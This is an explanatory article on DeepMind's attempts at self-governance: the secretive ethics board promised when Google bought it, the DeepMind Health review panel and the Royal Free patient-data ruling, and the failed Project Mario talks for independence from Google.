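# DeepMind's ethics boards and its attempts to win independence from Google

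## The ethics board promised when Google bought DeepMind

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence laboratory in London. Demis Hassabis, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg founded it in 2010, and Google bought it in January 2014. As a condition of the sale, Google agreed to an ethics and safety board. The founders later appointed an Independent Review Panel of outsiders to review their health work, and spent years trying to regain independence from Google in talks code-named Project Mario. None of the three efforts lasted as planned. They make DeepMind an early test of AI self-governance, in which an AI company sets rules and oversight for itself that no law requires.

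### The founders and the sale

Hassabis was a chess prodigy who designed video games and then took a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London, where he met Legg. Suleyman was a friend from Hassabis's school years. The three wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual tasks as well as people can. The company raised £2m at the start, £1.4m of it from the Silicon Valley investor Peter Thiel, according to Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* (2019), an investigation for The Economist's 1843 magazine.

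The founders also feared what they were trying to build. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023), in *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times history of the rivalries behind AI, connect all three men with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher whose circle had become fixated on the technology's dangers. Yudkowsky introduced Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis soon shared the worry with Elon Musk. Over lunch at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, Musk described his plan to settle Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there. Musk put $5m into DeepMind to monitor its work, according to Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*. The founders still believed that people who understood the risks were the right people to build the technology, and Suleyman told the Times that the goal was to mitigate the downsides,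 not to pause development.

Hassabis had always told employees that DeepMind would stay independent, which he saw as the best way to keep its technology from becoming dangerous. Metz and colleagues attribute his change of mind to the price of talent. After a breakthrough in image recognition in 2012, the Toronto professor Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students auctioned their services. DeepMind took part but quickly dropped out, and Google won at $44m. Hassabis decided that he had no choice but to sell. Hodson thought DeepMind was under less pressure to sell, because it had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched a plan to pay for research by designing games. Hassabis himself said in an interview for Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026) that the founders knew they were in some ways underselling, but that Google's enormous computing power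 would bring AGI sooner.

Reports of the price vary. The Center for Journalism Ethics' *Do data robots need their own set of ethics?*, written soon after the sale, gives $400m. Fortune's interviewer put it at about $500m, Hodson at $600m, and Metz and colleagues, in the Times, at $650m. Shead (2016), a reporter at Business Insider, gave £400m, which was roughly $650m at the early 2014 exchange rate.

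Metz and colleagues report that Facebook was also pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012, and that the founders set two conditions for any buyer. Nobody could use DeepMind's technology for military purposes, and an independent board of technologists and ethicists had to oversee its AGI technology. Google accepted these conditions. Mark Zuckerberg refused them, though he offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did.

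The rival bid gave the founders leverage, since a laboratory with only one potential buyer could hardly have set conditions for a company of Google's size. It is also the best evidence that they were serious about the conditions, because they gave up money by rejecting it. That evidence is not conclusive, since when Fortune asked Hassabis why he had sold to Google, he talked about the mission and computing power and did not mention the safety terms.

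Other accounts of the deal say the military promise also covered surveillance, but Metz and colleagues mention only military use and do not explain how DeepMind could have enforced the promise against its owner. Google later dropped a ban on military use from its own AI principles, as Axios reported in *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025).

### The leak and the silence

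The public learned of the 2014 ethics board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. The leak revealed little except that Google had agreed to a board, and within days people were speculating about the rest. In *Inside Google's Mysterious Ethics Board*, the professional ethicists Lin and Selinger (2014) tried to calm the speculation but could only list questions. They asked whether the purchase of DeepMind was connected to the seven robotics companies Google had bought the previous December, one of which held contracts with the US military, and whether the board was a basic precaution or a last-ditch attempt to save humanity from extinction. They also pointed out that DeepMind's insistence on a board was itself unnerving, because nobody outside could tell what had prompted it.

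Hassabis confirmed part of the story later in 2014, months after the sale, when he was still setting up the board. 9to5Google's *DeepMind's Demis Hassabis is setting up an ethics board inside Google* quotes an MIT Technology Review profile in which he said that people at Google needed to be "cognizant of" advanced AI. He added, laughing, that DeepMind was still playing Atari games.

By March 2016, Shead considered the identity of the board's members one of the biggest mysteries in the technology industry. Google and DeepMind both refused to name them. At about the same time, Hassabis gave DeepMind's fullest public description of the board so far. According to Technology Review's *How Google Plans to Solve Artificial Intelligence* (2016), it was an internal board of philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople, and Hassabis said the company would probably disclose their names "shortly". He was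 also trying to convene a second, external board that several computing companies would share.

In October 2017 the Guardian reported that the board had convened in early 2016 but that its members and the subjects of its discussions were still unknown, according to Silicon Republic's *Google-owned DeepMind will examine AI's potential impact on society* (2017). The Guardian was covering the launch of DeepMind Ethics & Society, a research unit that is easy to confuse with the 2014 ethics board. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) explains that the unit was set up to study AI's effects on society, with advice from outside fellows, rather than to oversee DeepMind's technology. In March 2019, five years after the sale, Hodson still could not name the ethics board's full membership.

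To judge an oversight body, outsiders need to know at least who sits on it, when it meets and what it can stop. In those five years, Google and DeepMind disclosed the professions of some members but nothing about when the board met or what it could stop. The board may have been active, but the companies had gained a public reputation for caution from something the public could not check. They could also have broken their promise with little consequence, because nobody outside would have seen it happen.

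### The meeting at SpaceX

Almost everything known about the board's work comes from later accounts of one meeting. Metz and colleagues at the Times, relying on three people familiar with the meeting, report that DeepMind's ethics board first met on August 14, 2015, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk's biographer, Isaacson, calls the body a "safety council" and names five of those present: Musk, Hassabis, Google's co-founder Larry Page, Google's chairman Eric Schmidt and LinkedIn's co-founder Reid Hoffman. A few others also attended. Isaacson writes that the council never met again and that Musk left convinced it was worthless. Neither Isaacson nor the Times reporters mention any decision by the board.

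The board's membership partly explains why. Page and Schmidt ran the company the board was supposed to restrain, and Hassabis ran the laboratory it was supposed to oversee. Musk was not neutral either. He had tried to raise money to block the sale, and had told Hassabis in an hour-long call that Page should not control the future of AI. He and Page had also quarrelled bitterly over whether it would matter if machines replaced humanity. Page thought this would simply be the next stage of evolution, and their disagreement left the board with no common ground for writing safety rules.

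Musk was also about to become a competitor. On May 25, 2015, almost three months before Musk hosted the board, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, emailed him to suggest that if someone was going to build advanced AI, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Musk answered that this was "Probably worth a conversation", according to Tom's Hardware, which drew on emails released in later litigation. The conversation led to a dinner that summer and, before the end of the year, to OpenAI, a laboratory that Musk and Altman founded to counter Google. After that Musk could not plausibly have stayed on as an overseer, because he would have needed to see DeepMind's unpublished results and plans, and DeepMind could not show those to the co-founder of its main rival. Hoffman also later sat on OpenAI's board.

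The sources disagree about the dates. Isaacson places the meeting before Musk's talk with President Obama in May 2015, and he puts the quarrel with Page at a birthday party in 2013, while Metz and colleagues at the Times date the quarrel to July 2015. August 2015 is the better date for the meeting, because the Times reporters give an exact day and had three sources for their account of it. But the disagreement is a reason for caution about accounts that rely on participants' memories. Isaacson worked closely with Musk. Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026), the fullest recent source on DeepMind, draws on extensive interviews with Hassabis, along with conversations with collaborators and critics, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*. Musk and Hassabis each had reason to remember the board in a way that suited what he did next.

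It is also unclear whether the group at SpaceX was the same body that the Guardian described as having convened in early 2016. The dates allow it, because a board that first met in August could have kept meeting into the new year. But Isaacson states explicitly that the council never met again, and the people he names were executives and investors, whereas Hassabis in 2016 spoke of an internal board with philosophers and lawyers on it. Some of those could have been among the unnamed guests at SpaceX, but the simpler reading is that the first group collapsed, probably because of OpenAI, and that DeepMind put together a second one. If so, Google's promise still held after the first board collapsed, but the replacement was internal, and the founders had originally asked for an independent board.

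### The Ethics and Safety Review Agreement

Hodson's article is the only one of these accounts to describe a legal document behind the board. He spoke to 25 people, most of them anonymously, and Hassabis declined to be interviewed. One source familiar with the sale told him that Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement in the year before the sale closed, and that senior barristers in London had drawn it up. According to Hodson, the agreement's central term gives control of DeepMind's core AGI technology, whenever it is created, to a governing panel called the Ethics Board. This would prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property. The same source insisted that the board was more than a cosmetic concession and gave DeepMind solid legal backing. A second source, close to both companies, said that all three founders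 sat on the board.

DeepMind refused to answer detailed questions about the agreement. It did not deny that the agreement existed, and said only that ethics oversight had been a priority from the earliest days.

If Hodson's source was right, the 2014 ethics board had far more power on paper than the SpaceX meeting suggests. But the contract, as he describes it, covered only AGI, which DeepMind had not built. In 2019 its programs played board games and predicted the shapes of proteins. Hodson does not report how the contract defined AGI, who would decide that DeepMind had reached it, or how the board would vote, and a dispute would depend on those terms. Google could accept such a contract without giving up much immediately, because it could still use everything DeepMind built in the meantime.

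The founders' seats on the board also affected whom it would protect. The condition Metz and colleagues describe was an independent board, which would have protected the public from mistakes by both Google and DeepMind. A panel that included all three founders would have protected DeepMind from Google. Hodson presents it largely in that light, as one of several ways Hassabis could keep control of his laboratory, along with his researchers' loyalty and a steady supply of good publicity. Protecting DeepMind would also protect the public only as long as the founders were the people the public should trust with AGI. The founders do not seem to have thought the contract sufficient, or they would have had less reason to pursue Project Mario.

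The leak, Hassabis's on-the-record remarks and later reporting show that Google promised an ethics board and that some group met under that name at least once, but not whether the board ever had power over a decision. Outsiders could not have distinguished a board that quietly vetoed a project from one that never met again. The closest to direct evidence is a comment Hassabis made to Technology Review in the spring of 2016. He said that DeepMind's engineers did not yet need ethics advice in planning their experiments, and that the board's work at that stage was "more about getting everyone up to speed".

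## The DeepMind Health reviewers and what their reports show

In 2016, while DeepMind was still refusing to name the members of the 2014 ethics board, Suleyman recruited nine outsiders to review the company's health work. DeepMind published their names and let them speak to the press. This Independent Review Panel issued annual reports in 2017 and 2018, and DeepMind answered both in writing. Outsiders can therefore see what the panel recommended and what DeepMind did about it, which nobody could do for the ethics board. However, the panel covered only health and had no say over AGI.

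### Streams and the Royal Free records

DeepMind (2016) announced DeepMind Health on February 24, 2016, as a unit to build tools for Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Suleyman led it, and it grew from about 15 people to more than 100, according to a news story that MacSurfer carried. Its best-known product was Streams, a phone app developed with the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, a large hospital group.

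Streams was designed to spot acute kidney injury, sudden damage to the kidneys that affects 13–18% of hospital patients. As the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) explained in its first annual report, the condition has few early symptoms, and doctors usually detect it from a blood test that shows rising creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. On a busy ward, hours or days can pass before anyone reads the result. The NHS already had a standard algorithm for recognising the rise. Streams used no artificial intelligence and sent that algorithm's alerts to a clinician's phone with the patient's earlier results.

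To test the app, the Royal Free gave DeepMind identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients, going back five years. Powles and Hodson (2017), in *Google DeepMind and healthcare in an age of algorithms*, reconstructed the deal from contracts and freedom of information requests. The trust signed an eight-page agreement with Google's British subsidiary on September 29, 2015, and the transfer began on November 18. The records included every blood test and hospital admission from those five years, even for people who had only come in with a broken bone, and nobody told the patients. The agreement also let DeepMind build tools for many other illnesses, though the company insisted publicly that it was only working on kidneys. DeepMind's launch announcement did not mention the scale of the transfer, which the public learned of on April 29, 2016, from Hodson's investigation in New Scientist,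 three years before his article on the ethics board's legal agreement.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces British data protection law, investigated for a year and found the Royal Free at fault, not DeepMind. According to the ICO's statement *Royal Free*, which announced the ruling on July 3, 2017, the trust broke the Data Protection Act when it supplied the records, and its failings included not adequately telling patients about the test. According to DeepMind's summary, the commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, was also not satisfied that there was a legal basis for using the records in testing. Digital Health, a trade news site, reported that her letter to the trust listed breaches of four of the act's eight principles, which concern fair and lawful processing, excessive data, patients' rights and security. She asked the trust to establish a proper legal basis, assess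 the effect on privacy and commission an outside audit. She did not fine it, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data*.

The finding depended on the legal distinction between a "data controller", which decides why and how to use personal data and bears most of the responsibility, and a "data processor", which only handles the data on the controller's behalf. Denham treated the Royal Free as the controller and DeepMind as its processor. Powles and Hodson had argued a few months earlier that DeepMind had so much discretion over the data that it was arguably a joint controller, whatever the contract called it. Their argument would have made DeepMind share the blame, but Denham did not adopt it. DeepMind still admitted a mistake in a statement that the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) reprinted in its second annual report.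 The company said that it had underestimated the rules around patient data and had built a tool for clinicians without thinking of itself as accountable to patients.

### Whether the panel came before the controversy

Sources disagree about when and why DeepMind created the panel. The Science Media Centre's *Launch of report from DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel* dates it to June 2016 and describes it as a response to criticism, and Research Professional News also links it to concerns about the Royal Free project. DeepMind and the panel say it began with the unit in February.

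Press coverage from two months before the New Scientist investigation confirms DeepMind's account. TNW's *Google’s first DeepMind AI health project is missing something* (2016), published the day after the launch, already mentions unpaid independent review with published findings. Digital Health's *Google’s AI outfit focuses on health tech*, another launch story, reports that a group of reviewers would meet four times a year to examine data agreements and privacy measures. According to Powles and Hodson, the panel first met in June 2016, which probably explains the later date.

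DeepMind may still have expected trouble. By the launch, it had held the Royal Free's records for three months, and TNW guessed at the time that the reviewers were there to calm fears about Google.

### How the panel worked

Suleyman picked the members himself. He chose the fields he needed, then looked for people with expertise in them and a reputation for integrity who, as he put it, "could be angry and critical". None had worked with him before, and many had never met him. They included Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet; the technology investor Eileen Burbidge; and the former MP Julian Huppert, whom the others elected as chair.

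DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 a year for a secretariat and outside experts. The panel spent £59,315 in its first year, and DeepMind agreed to cover the difference. The reviewers could hire anyone without the company's approval, and they saw its hospital contracts without redactions. They signed no non-disclosure agreements, though Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers had needed some persuading. DeepMind required only an annual report from them. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised this design in comments collected by the Science Media Centre and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to do the same.

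The reviewers were unpaid at first, as a mark of independence, but they found the workload unsustainable and asked for an honorarium. In *Independent Reviewers*, its written response to the first report, DeepMind Health agreed to pay each of them £6,157 a year, the standard rate for an NHS non-executive director. It also asked for at least five working days' notice before they published anything outside the annual report. Under a new appointments process, the panel's chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but Suleyman, DeepMind's head of applied AI, would make the final decision. The fee was modest and the notice period short, but control over appointments was a bigger weakness because DeepMind could have replaced a difficult panel with an easier one as members' terms ran out.

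The panel could investigate and publish, but it could not block a contract, a product or a transfer of data, make DeepMind follow its advice, or stop DeepMind or Google from closing it. Powles and Hodson, writing before the panel had published anything, also objected that DeepMind had chosen its own overseers and was arguably rewarding them with the prestige of association with a successful technology firm. They doubted that such people would ever disagree fundamentally with DeepMind, and they worried that the panel's existence would crowd out more sceptical outsiders.

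### The 2017 report

The panel spent part of its first budget on a legal opinion about DeepMind's deal with the Royal Free, the most serious controversy in DeepMind Health's history. Peter Wainman of the law firm Mills & Reeve concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor and found no evidence that it had broken its contracts or breached confidence. This matched the commissioner's ruling. The panel cleared DeepMind, but it had no authority over the Royal Free, so it declined to comment on whether the trust should have sent the records at all. It left that question to the regulator, which could examine both sides of the deal.

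The legal question also stayed open longer than the panel expected. In 2018 the outside audit that Denham had requested concluded that the Royal Free's use of Streams was lawful, and the panel noted that this agreed with its own advice. Soon afterwards the ICO (2018) wrote to the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health records, to ask for her views on the audit's treatment of confidentiality. The ICO remarked that her views might be quite different.

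The panel's other commissions were more practical. First Base Technologies, a security firm, tested the Streams app, its connections and the data centre, and found 11 vulnerabilities, ten of low severity and one of medium. Medical specialists recommended by the royal colleges reviewed Streams and two research projects, on eye scans and radiotherapy. They were positive about the technology but thought DeepMind had not always appreciated how hard it is to introduce something new into a hospital. Hu-Tech, an ergonomics consultancy, found that clinicians could not use the app's screens in surgical gloves and that a button labelled "Will you see this person" needed more work. The panel itself was most critical of DeepMind's work with the public, particularly its failure to address the fear that Google would get patient data.

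DeepMind Health accepted most of the recommendations, and the 2018 report shows what became of them. The panel had asked it to publish all future public-sector contracts with few or no redactions. The company agreed and later published its contract with a hospital in Yeovil. The promise was easy to keep, because DeepMind had already published its contracts with three other hospital trusts, but anybody could check whether it was kept. The ambiguous button also changed from a yes-or-no answer to three options.

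The panel had also called for an urgent strategy on public engagement. DeepMind Health promised consultation events, a patient advocate on its staff and clearer information on its website. A year later the panel wrote that public engagement had changed more radically than any other area of the unit's work. It still found no coherent plan for following up, and too few patients from ethnic minorities and poorer communities in the company's user group. DeepMind paid the group's patients with shopping vouchers, which the panel thought was hardest on the poorest. The reviewers found DeepMind Health's failure to explain its relationship with Google as conspicuous as it had been the year before.

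### The 2018 report

For its second report, the panel wrote 12 principles by which it would judge DeepMind Health every year. Nine described conduct that few companies would dispute: obeying the spirit as well as the letter of the law, protecting privacy, keeping data secure, designing for safety, relying on evidence, consulting patients, being transparent, treating employees well and letting staff raise concerns without fear. The other three concerned money and power: the people and hospitals who supplied data should benefit from what the company learned from it, and the company should encourage competition and not extract excessive profits from the public sector. DeepMind Health accepted the principles and assessed itself against all 12 in the same report.

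The panel then asked how DeepMind Health intended to make money. It had seen no plan to sell patient data or use it for advertising, and the contracts restricted what DeepMind could do with the data. But the company had not said where its income would come from. The reviewers suggested that it might earn its profits abroad, promote Google's cloud services, improve Alphabet's image or run as something like a charity. The founders, meanwhile, hoped that health would bring in income for an independent DeepMind. The panel warned that if the company stayed silent, people would suspect a hidden agenda, although the reviewers did not believe there was one.

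The panel warned of a possible monopoly, in which hospitals would depend so heavily on DeepMind's systems that they could not switch to a better or cheaper competitor. It was encouraged that the company used an open standard for exchanging health records and planned to build Streams from modules that a hospital could replace with another company's.

The reviewers' hardest questions were about Alphabet. They asked what would happen if Alphabet told DeepMind Health to do something it had promised not to do, or if a new chief executive wanted to change course. The law would still apply, but many of the commitments under review went further than the law required. The panel recommended that DeepMind Health find ways to make those commitments last through a change of leadership or a decision by its owners. It also questioned the promise on the unit's website that data would "never be connected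 to Google accounts or services". A breast-screening project was already going to use Google's cloud. The panel saw good security reasons for this, but pointed out that some people might think DeepMind had already broken its word.

Dominic King replied for the company in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* (King, 2018). He had helped to develop Hark, a hospital task-management app that DeepMind bought when it launched the health unit. He wrote that the company was still developing its ideas about the business model and would share them later. He responded to the recommendation about lasting commitments by promising more clarity about the contracts that bound DeepMind to use patient data only as hospitals instructed. This did not answer the panel, which had asked about promises that were not legally binding.

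### The end of the panel

On November 13, 2018, five months after King's reply, DeepMind announced that it was handing DeepMind Health to Google. Research Professional News reported that DeepMind gave the expansion of Streams as the reason and that the move would also end the panel. Google had made the kind of decision the reviewers had warned about, and the panel was one of the voluntary commitments it overrode. The 12 principles had lasted less than half a year, too short for one annual review.

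The handover also revived questions about DeepMind's repeated promise never to link Royal Free data to Google accounts, products or services. Powles and Hodson had pointed out in 2017 that this promise, even if sincere, had almost no basis in the agreement with the hospital. It therefore depended on the goodwill of whoever ran the unit, which was now Google.

The handover did not in itself connect patients' records to their Google accounts. Royal Free London replaced its DeepMind agreements with ones for Google Health UK only in September 2019, "after careful consideration", so the hospital had a choice, at least formally. King had been right that the contracts offered some protection, but they protected the hospitals' control over data, not outside review.

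### Brin's objection to outside reviewers

Mallaby reports in *The Infinity Machine* that Sergey Brin, who founded Google with Page, objected to giving outsiders this kind of role. Brin thought that people with a platform would use it to build their own reputations, and Mallaby agrees. Powles and Hodson also suspected the reviewers of caring about their reputations, but thought this would lead them to go easy on DeepMind, while Brin worried that they would harm the company by performing for an audience.

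Parts of the 2018 report fit Brin's view, because a reviewer who wanted attention might well have written them. The panel addressed its principles to every company in health technology, not just DeepMind Health, and made "no apology" for wanting others to improve. Huppert's foreword mentioned the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, which had exploited Facebook users' data, though DeepMind was not involved.

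Most of the text does not read like the work of people seeking attention. The reviewers wrote at length about alert fatigue, user testing and shopping vouchers. They praised DeepMind Health for setting a high standard in making Streams easy to use, and told suspicious readers that they did not believe the company had a hidden profit motive. Huppert was also stepping down under a term limit that the panel had imposed on itself. The harshest passages, on Alphabet, proved correct within months, so they are hard to dismiss as showing off. They are also evidence against Powles and Hodson's prediction, though the panel often praised the company and never condemned the Royal Free deal.

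Concern for reputation may even have made the panel useful. Suleyman had chosen its members partly for their standing, which would have suffered if they looked like DeepMind's cheerleaders, a danger they acknowledged in their first report. This was the one outside panel that DeepMind appointed, and its published work gives little support to Brin and Mallaby's objection. They could still be right about a board with power over AGI. It would attract far more publicity than a panel that examined a kidney app, and its members would have more to gain from a public fight.

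Reports like these let outsiders compare what reviewers asked for with what a company did, but not tell whether the company would have changed anyway. The commissioner's ruling came out two days before the panel's first report, so DeepMind was already under pressure to take patients more seriously. The reports also contain only what the reviewers chose to print. In 2018 the panel wrote that it had discussed DeepMind Health's business plans with the company in detail, and it urged the company to publish them. The panel had signed no agreement against describing the plans, but it revealed almost nothing of what it had heard.

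## The negotiations for independence, as participants and the press describe them

The health reviewers could criticise DeepMind in public, but they could not stop Google from taking over the unit they reviewed. The talks about independence, known as Project Mario, dealt with the cause of that weakness, Google's ownership of the laboratory. DeepMind and Google traded proposals from 2015 to 2018, each of which would have taken some control away from Google. They negotiated in private, and the public record consists mainly of Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, interviews that Suleyman gave after leaving Google, and Parmy Olson's May 2021 article in the Wall Street Journal.

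### A board of nine inside Alphabet

In 2015 Google reorganised under a new holding company, Alphabet, which owned Google and several semi-independent companies called "bets". The first proposal would have kept DeepMind inside Alphabet but given it a board of nine, with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. According to Mallaby, the two sides discussed this 3-3-3 board in 2015 and 2016 and had a term sheet by the summer of 2016. A term sheet summarises the main points of a deal and is usually not binding until lawyers turn it into contracts.

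Suppose Google wanted to put a new DeepMind system into one of its products and the founders thought the system was unsafe. Without a nine-member board, Google could order it done. On the board, Alphabet's three members would vote for the plan and DeepMind's three against it, so either side would need two of the three independents to reach a majority of five.

Even a slight bias among the independents would matter. If each decided separately and was equally likely to favour either side, Alphabet would win half of these disputes. If each had a two-in-three chance of favouring Alphabet, Alphabet would win about 74%.

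Control would therefore depend on who appointed the independents. If Alphabet chose all three, it would in effect have six votes. If each side chose one and they agreed on the third, that third person would probably decide every serious dispute. Requiring both sides to approve all three would prevent either from packing the board, but a side that preferred the status quo could refuse every candidate and leave the board tied three to three. The independents could also choose their own successors, which would free them from both companies without making them answerable to the public.

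British company law lets shareholders remove a director by a simple majority, even if the company has promised that director the job. So if the board's nine members had been directors of DeepMind's British company, Google could in principle have dismissed the independent ones after losing a vote, unless the company's constitution or a separate contract protected them. A good contract would have made this expensive and embarrassing for Google, but Google would still have owned DeepMind, and the later proposals went further.

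### The threat to leave

When the board did not materialise, the founders looked for money to leave Google. Mallaby writes that they sought $5 billion. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026), an article about his book, reports that Hassabis and Suleyman recruited Reid Hoffman, a guest at the SpaceX meeting, to pledge $1 billion towards spinning DeepMind out of Google.

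Hoffman described Suleyman as an old friend in *Welcome, Mustafa Suleyman*, which announced that Suleyman was joining Hoffman's venture capital firm, Greylock. The two men later founded an AI company together. Hoffman's pledge shows that at least one very rich person took the plan seriously, but given their friendship, it is weak evidence that other investors would have paid for a laboratory that might never return their money. The plan also needed another $4 billion. Planned spending in the later term sheet, from 2018, was about $1.5 billion a year, which would have used up Hoffman's pledge in eight months and the full $5 billion in a little over three years.

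The founders' main leverage was their staff. Google owned what DeepMind had built, but it could not stop researchers from resigning, and many of them were loyal to Hassabis. If the founders and researchers had left together, Google would have lost much of the expertise it had bought. But the founders would have had to start again without Google's computers, which were part of the reason Hassabis had sold the company. The threat of resignations was probably strong enough to keep Google negotiating, but not to make it give up DeepMind.

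### Splitting the laboratory

In 2017 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, proposed splitting DeepMind in two instead. The laboratory was already divided between applied work and long-term research towards AGI. Suleyman ran the "applied" division, which looked for practical uses of the research in health, energy and other fields, according to *Google DeepMind Co-Founder Placed on Leave From AI Lab* (Turner and Bergen, 2019). Splitting the laboratory there would have let Google keep the work it could use soonest and made the rest easier to part with.

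A company with only the research would have been a worse deal for DeepMind than it looked. Without the income the founders hoped to earn from health, it would have had prestige and very high costs but little to sell, so it would have depended on whoever agreed to fund it.

The 2018 term sheet provided for $15 billion over ten years to fund an independent research company. It came closer than any other proposal to what the founders wanted. But that November Google took over the health unit, an important part of the applied work, while the research side was still not independent.

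### A company without shareholders

The founders called their proposed independent DeepMind a "global interest company". British law has no such category, so they planned to make it a company limited by guarantee, a structure common among nonprofits.

A company limited by guarantee has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises to pay a small sum, often £1, if the company fails. Members elect the directors, as shareholders do in an ordinary company, but they normally receive no dividends, and the company spends its surplus on its own purposes. Alphabet could have given money to such a company, bought research from it or become a member, but it could not have owned or sold the company, or counted the company's future profits as Alphabet's own.

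In a September 2023 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Suleyman said the law would have required the company to consider everyone with a stake in its decisions. He said its charter would have included an ethics and safety mission for developing AGI, and it could have spent "vast amounts" of its income on scientific and social work. Such a charter has some force under British law, because directors must normally run a company for the benefit of its members but must pursue a wider purpose if the company has one. A director could therefore have turned down a profitable but dangerous project without failing in this duty, and might have been obliged to.

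The charter would still have depended on the company's members, who in a British company can usually rewrite the constitution with three-quarters of the votes, although the founding documents can make particular clauses harder to change. An outsider who thought DeepMind was neglecting its mission would normally have had no right to sue. So the choice of members would have mattered as much as the choice of independents on the 3-3-3 board. A membership made up of the founders and their friends would have had the same weakness as the founders' seats on the 2014 ethics board.

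Funding was the other weak point. Ten years is a long commitment in business, but a laboratory that expected to need more money would have had to consider its funder's wishes well before the ten years ended.

### Why Google could refuse

Google had no obligation to grant DeepMind independence. It owned DeepMind's shares, and through them its intellectual property, so the founders could not change the company's legal form without Google's consent. Hodson reported that DeepMind was supposed to operate as a separate entity after the sale, but that arrangement concerned how Google would run the company, not who owned it. The only contract known to limit Google's power, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, covered AGI, which did not yet exist.

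DeepMind also depended on Google for its income. In the interview that accompanied Greylock's announcement, Suleyman described Google as DeepMind's "only customer". That was still broadly true years after the talks ended. In its accounts for 2024, DeepMind (2025) describes its business as providing research and development services to other companies in the group, and it relies on those companies for staff. It made a profit of £174m that year, but this is poor evidence that it could have survived alone, because all its customers had the same owner. The accounts list two directors, Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, neither of whom was a founder.

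Google had understandable reasons for refusing. According to The Verge's summary of Olson's article, reposted by TechYes, Google told DeepMind that a nonprofit-style structure made no sense when Google had put so much money into the laboratory. Fudzilla's *Google calls off Deepmind talks* (2021), which also summarises the article, notes that Pichai had called AI the key to Google's future. DeepMind's research was already useful to the rest of the company. Suleyman told Hoffman that it had cut the energy needed to cool Google's data centres by 30%. From Google's point of view, the founders had taken its money in 2014 and several years of funding since, and now wanted it to give away a technology it expected to depend on while continuing to pay for it.

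According to Olson's sources, the founders replied that a single corporate entity should not control AI as powerful as the kind they were researching. This is a serious argument, and Google's spending does not answer it. Paying for research gives a company a good claim to a share of the results, but the founders could have met that claim by licensing their technology to Google while keeping control of its development. Their own plan did not fully answer the argument either, because an independent DeepMind would still have been a single corporate entity, presumably run by Hassabis. Mallaby told Axios that the classic criticism of Hassabis is that he is so consumed with winning the race to build AI that it distorts DeepMind's mission. Anyone who accepted that criticism would have wanted to know a lot about the new company's members before preferring it to Google.

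### Suleyman's explanation

Suleyman told 80,000 Hours that Alphabet "got cold feet" because of a separate ethics council that Google set up in 2019. He said he and his colleagues had spent two years preparing the council. Its outside members could not block a technology and would have seen only what Google and DeepMind chose to show them. The appointment of Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, set off a public campaign over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Members resigned, and the council collapsed within about a week. By his account, Alphabet's executives concluded that a global interest company would end the same way.

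The council's collapse probably gave executives who already disliked the plan a good reason to stop considering it. A public quarrel had destroyed a council with no power, and a board that controlled AGI would have been a much bigger target. Brin was also already wary of giving outsiders a platform. But the collapse was a better argument against appointing controversial public figures than against a company without shareholders, which could have chosen its directors quietly. Google would have had the same objections about money and control even if the council had succeeded.

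Suleyman had some interest in explaining the failure this way, since it blames campaigners and nervous executives rather than the proposal or the people who negotiated it. He was more diplomatic in the earlier conversation with Hoffman, where he called Google a partner that believed in the same future and said that "we made a lot of mistakes" in setting up the 2014 ethics board. Neither man mentioned Hoffman's $1 billion pledge, even though they discussed DeepMind's legal structure. Listeners would have come away thinking that DeepMind had tried some interesting ideas about governance, without learning that its founders had sought billions of dollars to break away from Google.

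By 2023 Mustafa Suleyman was pessimistic about AI companies governing themselves. He told 80,000 Hours that he had spent a huge part of his ten years at DeepMind trying to establish outside oversight, and that it had been painful because "power doesn't want that". He was publishing *The Coming Wave*, a book about containing AI and other new technologies. It proposes ten steps, starting with technical safety work by developers and widening to include the rest of society. In the interview he said that real change would come from regulation. He also doubted that university researchers could audit AI companies for long, because many of them would later take jobs at a competitor. He preferred professional security testers, whose work depends on keeping clients' secrets but who can still say publicly whether a company meets a standard.

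Suleyman had wanted DeepMind to become a company that no investor could own, but he chose a less ambitious structure for his next company, Inflection AI. Inflection, which he founded with Hoffman and Karén Simonyan, was a public benefit corporation, an American type of company whose directors must balance a stated public benefit against profit. In Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he presented such companies as experiments in governance. They still have shareholders, however, and Inflection raised more than a billion dollars.

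### When the talks ended

The accounts agree on the main points: the founders wanted a legal structure like a nonprofit's, they negotiated for years, and Google turned them down. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Mallaby interviewed Suleyman as well as Hassabis, so his book is not independent of Suleyman's own interviews. The Journal did not name its sources, so readers cannot tell whether they included people who later spoke to Mallaby.

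The accounts differ on when the negotiations ended. Suleyman's implies that the plan was abandoned in the spring of 2019, when the ethics council collapsed. In Mallaby's account, as reported by Axios, lawyers and bankers worked on the separation for three years, which also fits an end around 2019 better than one in 2021. Olson reported in May 2021 that DeepMind had told its staff "late last month", meaning April, that the talks were over.

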